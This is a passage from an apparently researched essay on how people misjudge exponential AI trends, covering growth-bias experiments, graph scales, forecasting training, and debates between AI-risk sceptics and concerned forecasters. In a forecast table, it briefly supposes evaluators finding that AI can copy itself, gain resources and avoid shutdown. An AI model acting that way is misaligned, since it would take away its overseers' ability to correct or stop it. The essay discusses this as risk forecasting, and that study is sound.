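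The third study tested whether projecting growth in small steps changes people's estimates. Everyone learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. One group estimated only the number 15 days ahead, while the other first estimated it for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. The second group's final estimates were 2.7 times as large, and this group was also more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. The evidence for the effect on support is weaker. If the steps made no difference, a gap in support at least this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% for the gap in estimates.

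Wagenaar and Sagaria found in 1975 that forecasting year by year didn't help. Lammers and colleagues suggest that their participants learned more easily because the virus threatened them personally and was always in the news. A simpler explanation is that the participants in 2020 knew the doubling time and each step was exactly one doubling long, so they only had to double the last number five times. The participants in 1975 had to work out the growth factor from the numbers, and they applied the same factor, still much too small, at every step. If this is right, small steps help mainly when the speaker states the doubling time and matches the steps to it.

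The higher estimates were closer to what the stated doubling time implied, but they weren't necessarily better forecasts of the epidemic. Doubling every three days for 15 days is a 32-fold increase, and growth in the United States was about to slow sharply. In the week after 18 April, total deaths rose from 39,014 to 54,256, a doubling time of about 15 days. Small steps help people work out what a trend implies, but forecasting also requires judging whether the trend will continue. A speaker who teaches only the first skill can make an audience's forecasts worse.

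Researchers have also tried fuller explanations. In the German study *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, short educational messages reduced the bias and increased approval of distancing measures.

### Linear and logarithmic graphs

On a linear graph, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal amounts, such as 0 to 2,500 and 2,500 to 5,000. On a logarithmic graph, they represent equal multiples, such as 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth therefore appears as a steepening curve on a linear graph and as a straight line on a logarithmic one.

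There is good reason to expect logarithmic graphs to help with forecasting. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found, in experiments with 521 people, that participants extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. A logarithmic scale turns an exponential curve into a straight line, so people should be able to extend it with a ruler.

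In the largest test of the idea, logarithmic graphs did worse than linear ones. For *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of US COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. Roughly half saw a linear graph and the rest a logarithmic one. Participants said which of two weeks had the larger increase in deaths, answered a similar question about an invented disease, and forecast what the COVID-19 death total would be one week later.

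| Result | Linear graph | Logarithmic graph |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct week, COVID-19 | 84% | 41% |
| Chose the correct period, invented disease | 92% | 10% |
| Made an accurate forecast | 41% | 30% |
| Made an unreasonable forecast | 53% | 64% |

Here "accurate" means within the 95% range of a standard statistical forecast (about 49,200 to 62,600 deaths), and "unreasonable" means outside its 99% range. The actual total was 54,256.

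People who saw the logarithmic graph seem to have read it as if it were linear. On a logarithmic graph, a rise from 100 to 1,000 looks as large as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000, so someone who compares heights will think that about as many people died in the first period as in the second. Nine in ten people gave the wrong answer about the invented disease, which they couldn't have read about in the news.

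Other experiments favour logarithmic graphs for forecasting. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study of 122 people, the logarithmic scale brought predictions close to the correct values when growth was about 31% per period. Changing the range of the vertical axis didn't affect those predictions. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) finds neither scale better overall. People read values and past changes more accurately from linear graphs but predicted better from logarithmic ones. Their predictions tended to be too low with linear graphs and too high with logarithmic ones.

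The results are easier to reconcile if we separate reading a graph from extending it. Linear graphs are clearly better for reading, but logarithmic graphs can be better for extending, especially when growth is exponential, because the line is then straight. In April 2020 the growth in US deaths was slowing, so the line on Romano and colleagues' logarithmic graph was bending, and participants who saw that graph predicted too many deaths. This would happen if they continued the earlier, steeper part of the line, though we can't tell from the experiment whether they did.

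Researchers also disagree about whether the scale changes what people want governments to do. Romano and colleagues report that, compared with people who saw the logarithmic graph, those who saw the linear one worried more about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer. However, their support for closing businesses was weaker, and they would wear masks less often. Romano and colleagues add that Ryan and Evers also found an effect on policy preferences in a study a week later. But Sevi and colleagues found no effect among Canadians in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*.

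The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In Romano and colleagues' data, the two groups did not differ significantly on any policy question in a simple comparison, and their answers on mask-wearing were almost identical. Differences appear only after the researchers adjust for other answers, including how worried people were and how well they understood the graph. Participants gave these other answers after seeing the graph, so the graph may have affected those answers, and adjusting for them can create differences that the graph didn't cause. The safest conclusion is that the scale strongly affects what people understand but has little or no direct effect on the policies they support.

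A speaker who wants people to project a trend could show the logarithmic graph, explain that each gridline marks a value ten times the one below, and label a few points with their values. Before asking about the future, the speaker could ask the audience a simple question about the past, such as which year had the larger increase in hours. If many people get the first question wrong, the linear graph or a table is safer.

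### Tables and the number of data points

Plain tables should be used more often. Fansher and colleagues showed Americans five weeks of COVID-19 data as a table, a line graph or text in a news article, and asked for forecasts. Across three experiments with 1,565 people in total, those who saw tables made more accurate forecasts than those who saw line graphs, but those who saw graphs were more confident. This is a problem because confident people have less reason to check their answers.

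The wider evidence on whether tables or graphs work better is mixed. Fansher and colleagues cite an old review in which tables did better in 12 studies, graphs did better in seven, and there was no difference in ten. Those studies covered many tasks besides forecasting. Wagenaar and his colleagues did find that tables worked better for exponential growth. A table also makes each doubling easy to see if its rows are one doubling time apart, which fits the explanation of why small steps worked in 2020. But nobody seems to have tested that layout against an ordinary table.

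In the first of these experiments, 400 of the 1,198 participants forecast that the total number of cases so far would go down, which is impossible. Most of these forecasts were below 1,000, so many people may have thought the question was about new cases. Fansher and colleagues excluded them, which was reasonable for their purposes, but a speaker can't exclude a third of her audience, so she has to say clearly whether a number is a running total, a yearly amount or a level.

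Adding data to a graph doesn't help people see how fast a quantity is growing. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students in Leiden the same growth curve, presented as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw three numbers gave answers that were closer to the truth and about three times as high as the answers from students who saw seven. But they were no more sensitive to the growth rate. The larger gaps between the numbers just made them more willing to name a large figure. So their higher answers aren't a good reason to leave out data, particularly when the audience needs the full record to judge whether the trend is real.

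### Teaching the arithmetic

Schonger and Sele note that teaching people about exponential growth partly reduced the bias in some studies and had almost no effect in others. Someone can know the formula without using it, and few people can work out 1.26 to the power of 30 in their heads.

People can learn a shortcut, though. They can divide the time by the doubling time to get the number of doublings, then remember that ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. In the Swiss example, 30 days at three days per doubling is ten doublings, so 974 cases become roughly a million. An AI time horizon that doubles every six months doubles four times in two years, so it grows 16-fold.

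The shortcut also helps catch mistakes, which even experts on the bias make. In 2024, the University of Kansas press release *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* quoted Meikle comparing a billion dollars with the money from doubling a penny 64 times, given as "more than 184 billion dollars". But 60 doublings are six sets of ten, which multiply the penny by about a billion billion, and the other four multiply it by 16. That makes roughly 16 billion billion pennies, or $160 quadrillion. The full calculation gives about $184 quadrillion, a million times the amount in the press release.

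The penny is also a poor example for persuading a sceptic. $184 quadrillion is more than a thousand times the world's annual economic output, so no real penny could keep doubling like that. A listener may conclude that exponential growth is a mathematical trick unrelated to real technology. An example with five or six real doublings, such as the early growth of solar power, teaches the same arithmetic without that problem.

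### Savings experiments that measured behaviour

Most of these studies measured estimates or opinions, and ticking a box in support of social distancing takes little effort. Two field experiments on retirement savings measured what people did with their own money.

Gopi Shah Goda, Colleen Manchester and Aaron Sojourner (2014) mailed some University of Minnesota employees general information about saving and a projection of how extra contributions would increase their retirement income. On average, these employees raised their contributions by about $85 a year more than employees who received nothing. Most people changed nothing, but those who changed their contributions raised them by over $1,000 a year. The projection accounted for compounding, so readers didn't have to understand it. Some of the effect may have come from the mailing's reminder about their pension and the enclosed forms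 for changing it.

Changcheng Song (2020) instead taught households in rural China about compound interest, and their pension contributions rose by about 40%. The effect was larger among people who had underestimated compound interest than among those who had overestimated it. This suggests the lesson worked partly by correcting a mistake, because a general push to save more should have affected both groups about equally.

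Both experiments had advantages that a talk about AI lacks. The savers could act immediately by changing one number, and they would receive the benefit themselves. They also had little reason to doubt the projection, since interest on savings is familiar. The results show that correcting or bypassing exponential growth bias can change behaviour when there are no other obstacles.

### When a lower forecast is sensible

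Some of what looks like exponential growth bias may be good judgement. Trend damping, or forecasting less change than the trend implies, is often correct because most real growth eventually slows. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) acknowledges that models with a limit may be more suitable for long-run forecasts for this reason.

Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers (2013) tested why people damp trends, meaning that they forecast less growth than the data imply. When a trend was shallow or already slowing, participants forecast too much growth instead. This counts against the explanation that people start from the last data point and don't move far enough away from it, because that would make them underestimate every upward trend. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people expect new trends to resemble the ones they usually meet. This expectation makes their forecasts good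 for ordinary trends but poor for unusually fast ones.

Whether the objection applies depends on what the question tells people to assume. Schonger and Sele told their students how fast the disease was spreading and asked for the result. Wagenaar and Timmers told theirs to assume that "the process goes on uninhibited". In both studies, an answer that was too low was wrong, even if it would be sensible to expect a real epidemic to slow. Trend damping can still explain the mistake if people carry over a habit from real life.

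The objection is much stronger for real forecasts, such as those in the experiments by Fansher and colleagues. An American who guessed in March 2020 that COVID-19 cases would grow more slowly than before may have expected lockdowns to work. For AI, the case for damping depends on how close any limit is. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and concluded that the curve's steepest point had already passed. Time horizons have risen sharply since then.

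A speaker can distinguish damping from exponential growth bias, which is a miscalculation, by asking listeners both to calculate where a trend leads and to say what they actually expect. Listeners who calculate correctly but expect a lower figure are predicting that growth will slow.

### One AI trend in two formats

All these remedies come from research on epidemics, savings or abstract numbers, and nobody appears to have published a test of any of them on AI trends. Meikle's Study 3 measured the bias but didn't test a remedy. The remedies might transfer well because the arithmetic is the same, but they might work less well because people understand a COVID-19 case much better than a time horizon and can't get weekly figures on AI progress from the news.

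A trend in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) shows how much the format could matter. The paper describes AI capabilities as doubling every seven months, or growing by more than 200% a year. It extends the trend to project that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4 by 2030, but cautions that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

A weak way to present this would be: "AI capabilities are growing by over 200% a year and will be 5,000 times greater than GPT-4's by 2030." This gives a growth rate instead of a doubling time, and many listeners will take 200% growth to mean doubling when it means tripling. It skips straight to 2030, so listeners can't follow the steps in between. And "5,000 times greater" has no clear meaning, because people can't picture something 5,000 times more capable than a chatbot.

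A better version starts with something the audience can picture: "In April 2026, the best AI systems succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The length of these tasks has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, when will AI be able to do a task that takes a person a 40-hour week?" The speaker then shows this table with the last two columns empty and asks the audience to fill them in.

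| Doublings | Task length | Date if doubling takes 4 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 hours | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| 1 | 6 hours | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| 2 | 12 hours | December 2026 | June 2027 |
| 3 | 24 hours | April 2027 | January 2028 |
| 4 | 48 hours | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Each step in the table is one doubling, and the listener uses the doubling time to work out a date. By this projection, AI would reach a 40-hour task shortly before the last row, in the summer of 2027 or the summer of 2028, depending on which doubling time is right. After filling in the table, she should write down the date she expects and, if it differs from the table's, the main reason why.

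## Forecasting practice and structured debate

A listener who writes down a date and a reason has made a forecast, and she can learn from it if someone checks it later. She can also debate someone whose date is very different. Both take hours or weeks, so they suit a course, a policy team or a company board better than a public lecture. An hour of training makes people slightly better at forecasting world politics, and some people who keep forecasting AI seem to improve. Debate has a weaker record, since months of argument in two careful attempts hardly changed anyone's estimate of the risk from AI.

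### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score. The scorer takes the difference between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't), squares the differences and adds them up. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that an AI will pass a certain exam by December, and so a 30% chance that it won't. If it passes, her score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)², or 0.18. If it doesn't, her score is 0.98. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

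| Forecast that the AI passes | Score if it passes | Score if it doesn't | Average score if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |

The last column shows that forecasters get the best average score by giving their honest estimates. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster does best by saying 70%, and one who exaggerates to 90% does no better than one who answers 50% to everything. Forecasters need scores on dozens of questions to learn much about their own accuracy.

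### An hour of training

The best evidence on forecasting training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in four yearly tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the team randomly assigned volunteers to training or a control group, and gave them 100 to 150 questions each year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

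The training never took more than an hour. In the first year, it taught people to find comparison classes, look at historical trends, average several estimates, use mathematical models where they exist, and watch for predictable biases. Later versions added advice on updating forecasts, reviewing mistakes and understanding political institutions.

Chang and colleagues illustrate comparison classes with the US claim in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons, and about 13% had weapons of mass destruction of some kind, compared with about 17% in the Middle East. These percentages couldn't prove that Iraq had no such weapons, but an analyst who started from any of them would have wanted strong evidence before becoming almost certain that it did.

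| Tournament | Control group's Brier score | Trained group's Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Year 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Year 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Year 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Even the largest gain is modest. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave the actual outcome a 56% probability would score about 0.39, and one who always gave it 59% would score about 0.34. Still, few interventions take so few resources and work four years in a row.

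It isn't clear which part of the training worked. Forecasts that trained participants explained with a comparison class were the most accurate, but participants chose when to use one, and questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier. In the first year, another randomly chosen group learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases instead. It improved by 11%, about as much as the group that learned about base rates. Perhaps any sensible training makes people take more care. Trained participants did return to their questions more often, making 4.3 forecasts per question in the third year compared with the control group's 1.9.

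Among both trained and untrained participants, those who had already competed for a year were no more accurate than newcomers. People who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, but they may also have been more motivated. The whole sample was unusually motivated, since the analysis covers only people who forecast on more than 30 questions in a year. About two thirds had some graduate education.

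### When the trend breaks

A comparison class helps when the future resembles the past cases in it. Most of the tournament questions covered events within a few months, and little usually changes over such a short period. Comparison classes can mislead when a lot changes, as with forecasts of AI in 2021.

That year Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores on two benchmarks for June 2022. Cotra and Kelsey Piper recount the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was about 7% when the benchmark appeared. The superforecasters predicted 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. On the MMLU exam questions, they predicted a rise from 44% to 57%, and the result was 68%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters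 did.

A forecaster who followed the Good Judgment training could easily have made the same mistake. The paper that introduced MATH had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Past results suggested a low score. The forecasters' worst error was to treat a score of 20% as nearly impossible when the benchmark was only months old. Widening their range would have helped them more than changing their central estimate, because nobody had enough data to know which trend to extend.

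In mid-2022 Steinhardt predicted AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks for July 2023. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU score fell at the 66th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster's results should be spread evenly from the 1st to the 99th percentile, so two results near the middle are a good sign but don't prove much, because they would also have landed there if his ranges had been far too wide.

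This kind of learning seems to be narrow. Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that summer had seen the same benchmark results, yet they predicted that milestones ChatGPT reached within months were still years away. For fast-moving trends, training should therefore add the size and direction of the forecaster's own recent errors as a comparison class.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A group can find out that it is overconfident before any answers are known. In late 2024, AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of the questions, readers gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what percentage of the other participants the best AI would beat in a well-known programming contest. Readers could give a range as wide as 0% to 100%, but no possible answer lay inside more than half of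 their ranges (Carlini, 2025). At least half of the ranges will therefore be wrong, whatever the answer turns out to be.

Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the quiz, both among readers who expected AI to replace everyone's job and among those who thought it was a fad. A miss on one question would be weaker evidence, because well-calibrated people who share the same information can all get it wrong. Some readers gave a 90% range for the value of the leading AI companies that ran only from $300 billion to $500 billion. Others were sure that AI would still lose to most programmers in 2027, though Carlini thought a model that already existed could probably beat half of them.

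A speaker can easily copy the quiz by asking for a 90% range on a question that the audience understands, showing everyone's ranges on one chart, and asking which single answer would fall inside the most ranges. If even that answer falls inside only half of them, the audience can see that their ranges are too narrow overall without waiting until 2027. The exercise doesn't show whether the ranges are too low or too high, and nobody has tested whether people give wider ones afterwards. Some groups don't need the lesson. The AI Digest's readers, for example, gave ranges for benchmark scores that were about wide enough.

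### How the LEAP panel changed its mind

The LEAP panellists, who answer new questions about AI every month, have revised their long-range views upwards. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ranking devised by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives these averages:

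| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. Their most common choice for the most likely level went from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. Most individuals changed little, though. Among participants who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

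This question was about AI's impact, so it can't show whether the panel now expects artificial general intelligence sooner. In 2026, the institute did ask when it would arrive. Assuming it arrives this century, the experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, but there are no earlier answers to the same question to compare these with.

The panel makes forecasts regularly but has still underestimated short-term progress. When the 2026 survey opened, METR's longest published time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A seven-month doubling time gives almost exactly that figure, while the faster four-month rate gives more than six hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*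 reports that, in a survey the previous winter, the median expert predicted AI would score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after that survey closed, though on a set of just 15 problems.

None of this AI evidence has a control group. Steinhardt and the LEAP panellists made forecasts repeatedly, but they also saw several years of startling news, which might have changed their minds anyway. Researchers would need to randomly assign some people to make scored forecasts about AI for a year and others only to read about it, then give both groups the same new questions. Until someone does this, the case for practice depends on the Good Judgment trials, which tested forecasting on other topics, and on the sensible idea that people learn more from errors they have written down.

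### Four months of paid argument

Forecasters can't wait for events to correct their estimates of human extinction risk, as they can with forecasts of next year's benchmarks. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) hoped that argument could provide some of that correction. But neither group in the tournament persuaded the other much, and by the end the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

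Discussion did affect agreement within each group. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the spread of participants' dates for an advanced AI system shrank by 38% among superforecasters but grew by 35% among AI experts. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have caused the increase. The superforecasters' growing agreement isn't clearly good news, since people can converge by deferring to one another.

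Months of discussion also left some superforecasters with inconsistent views. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so some of them must have contradicted themselves.

When the groups did influence each other, their forecasts did not always improve. Asked to forecast the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030, the experts started well above the superforecasters but came down after discussion, and the two groups ended at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Cotra and Piper expected a run to pass $1 billion by 2025. A commenter on their post thought the experts' forecasts were too low to begin with and much worse after discussion.

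Karger and colleagues suggest that the disagreement over extinction persisted because people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when no event could soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

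The overestimate is hard to explain as good judgement. The pattern of forecasts is weaker evidence, because many arguments for AI risk imply that progress will look ordinary for years and then become dangerous once AI surpasses people. Someone who sincerely holds that view should make unremarkable short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. Sceptics also face no embarrassment before 2100, so the explanation should apply to them too.

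### Eight weeks with the other camp

Some readers of the XPT results had a simpler explanation, that the superforecasters had a dozen other subjects to think about and perhaps never took in the case for AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

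The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. It also recruited 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The sceptics read essays arguing for concern and questioned outside experts. Each participant had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise the opponent's view.

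| Group | Median hours spent | Median risk before | Median risk after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Risk here means the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Even after eight weeks, the most worried sceptic was less worried than the least worried member of the other group. The strict definition explains only a little of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 1% among sceptics and 32% in the other group.

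A project with 22 hand-picked people can't show how the public would respond to a debate. These participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, and people with weaker opinions might change their views more.

### Did they understand each other?

The two sides mostly understood each other. After the project, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about its own views. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and the case for risk was too theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought controlling advanced AI was an unsolved technical problem and that competition would make companies careless.

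The sceptics' list had at least one gap. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the list left out the concerned side's own first point, that survival also requires many things to go right. A person can also summarise an argument accurately without appreciating how strong it is. But after 80 hours of work, ignorance of the arguments is no longer a good explanation for the sceptics' low estimates.

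### Short-run questions that can't settle it

The groups may have expected different things from AI in the next few years, in which case events would soon show who was right. Participants suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimate of the risk. The institute then asked participants to forecast the most promising ones, giving the chance of each event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

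| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| Most experts accept a theoretical solution to controlling AI | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
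| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives at least a 5% risk of extinction | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

The second row is the most relevant to whether better extrapolation will make people take AI risk seriously. The two groups could have agreed about how AI would progress and still disagreed about the danger. Both thought it unlikely that AI would solve novel maths problems by 2030, though the sceptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did. A correct forecast would have barely changed the sceptics' median estimate of the risk, which was 0.12% if AI solved the problems and 0.10% if it didn't. Faster US economic growth wasn't a crux for the typical member of either group.

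The question about evaluators, in the first row, was one of the best for reducing the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Part of the reason is that a person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever raising her estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. She expects to find her view confirmed in almost every likely future, and can change her mind by a large amount only if something happens that she considers very improbable.

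Participants also spent only about ten minutes on most of these questions, and there may be better ones that nobody thought of. Most of the questions resolve in 2030, and the institute says it is unclear how far anyone should then trust the more accurate group's forecast for 2100.

### Different views of history

Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

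When the forecasts cover a thousand years, the gap between the two groups nearly closes. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives very unhappy, and the concerned group gave 40%. This comparison uses a longer period and adds outcomes short of extinction, so it can't show how much each change narrows the gap. Several sceptics said they considered even a 1% risk far too high, so a speaker would be wrong to call them complacent.

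The two sides' dates rest on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Their opponents started from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as humans did on most continents. Eight weeks of discussion gave neither side a decisive reason to change its comparison class.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find the same thing in published arguments about whether AI will transform society. They argue that the two sides disagree less about the technology than about how technological change works, including whether its long-run pace keeps accelerating. Their oldest example, a warning about extrapolation, is from the 1900s, when the historian Henry Adams extended the doubling rate of coal extraction into a general law and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to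 infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini interpret texts instead of measuring beliefs, so they can't show how common these views are. Their work suggests, however, that a speaker should ask a doubtful listener which past change she has in mind.

### How far to trust a long argument

The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all five is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. People who find every step plausible can easily overlook how quickly the combined probability falls.

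The concerned group answered that safety also requires several steps. Someone has to solve the technical problem, companies have to use the solution, and governments have to stop those that don't. If each step has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all three happen is 51%. Counting steps therefore can't settle the disagreement, because the result depends on which outcome a person thinks needs explaining.

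Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret the sceptics' distrust of long arguments. One pointed out that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory because they have no past cases to cite. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, no matter who has to make them, and that this one's failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters counts against it. The second reader has a point, but those forecasters proved themselves mostly on questions about the next year or two, where distrusting long arguments rarely leads to mistakes.

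### What did move people

Participants changed their estimates more because of events than because of arguments. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like something learned from the discussion, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose.

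The sceptics said that evidence of dangerous behaviour would also raise their estimates. In the table above, a finding that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown raises their median tenfold, though only to 1%. But they were predicting their own reactions, and people can always find reasons to discount a test result once they see it.

Each group also expected to learn a great deal from changes of mind on its own side. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether safety researchers would become less worried. This might be conformity, but it might also be sensible, because when people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something important. In either case, people may learn more from a former sceptic they respect than from a stranger who presents better data.

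Structured argument has a better record in some other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. These scholars could collect new data together, but people who disagree about the year 2100 can't collect data from it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which conversations with an AI, tailored to each person's reasons, durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Most conspiracy theories make factual claims that evidence can refute, as does the belief that AI can't yet write working software. An estimate of extinction risk is harder to refute with evidence.

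An organiser with a day for a debate could therefore aim for a list of dated predictions instead of agreement. Each participant writes down her current estimate of the risk, an event that would change it, the chance of that event by 2028, and her estimate if it does and doesn't happen. These numbers have to be consistent, so if she puts the risk at 10%, gives the event a 20% chance and says it would raise her estimate to 30%, her estimate has to fall to 5% if it doesn't happen. Many people will find that they had planned to become more worried if the event happened but no less worried if it didn't. The organiser keeps the forms and returns them in 2028.

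## Helping people face unwelcome implications

People who agree about how far AI will advance can still disagree about what will follow, as the sceptics and the worried participants did after eight weeks of discussion. Someone can accept a growth rate and have good reasons to reject the conclusion drawn from it, such as expecting the trend to slow or doubting that it will cause the predicted harm. She may also reject the conclusion because she dislikes it, which is motivated reasoning. A speaker should respond differently in each case, but the cases are hard to tell apart, and experiments on AI have only partly separated them.

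### Rejecting the result of your own assumptions

In Study 4 of his dissertation, Meikle had participants supply the assumptions themselves so that they couldn't blame him for the conclusion. He randomly assigned 802 Americans to compare the intelligence of computers with that of either humans or chimpanzees. He defined intelligence as "the ability to accomplish complex goals" and offered answers from a million times less intelligent to a million times more. Participants then chose how much more intelligent computers become each year, from 1% to 250%. The survey calculated where their two answers would lead in 50 years, and participants rated how much they agreed with the result from 1 to 7.

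For example, a participant might say that humans are 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improve by 50% a year. That growth would multiply computers' intelligence by about 640 million over 50 years, so she would read that in 50 years computers will be roughly 600,000 times more intelligent than humans.

Average agreement was 4.29 when computers passed humans and 4.54 when they passed chimpanzees. The gap is about 0.16 standard deviations, less than what researchers usually call a small effect. Among the 318 participants who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations. Meikle suggests that people resist the idea of machines overtaking their own species because they want to feel competent and powerful.

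"Resist" is a strong word for these results. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average participants slightly agreed that computers would end up where their own assumptions implied, even when the comparison was with humans. The gap was wider among those who chose fast growth because they agreed more than the whole group about chimpanzees, while agreeing no less about humans.

The two claims also differ in ways other than unpleasantness. Computers already do many things that no chimpanzee can, so it is easier to believe that they will pull further ahead of chimpanzees. Participants chose a starting point for the species they were given, so the two groups may have been rating very different numbers. Some of the results weren't unwelcome. For example, if humans are 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and computers improve by 1% a year, humans will still be about 600 times more intelligent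 in 50 years.

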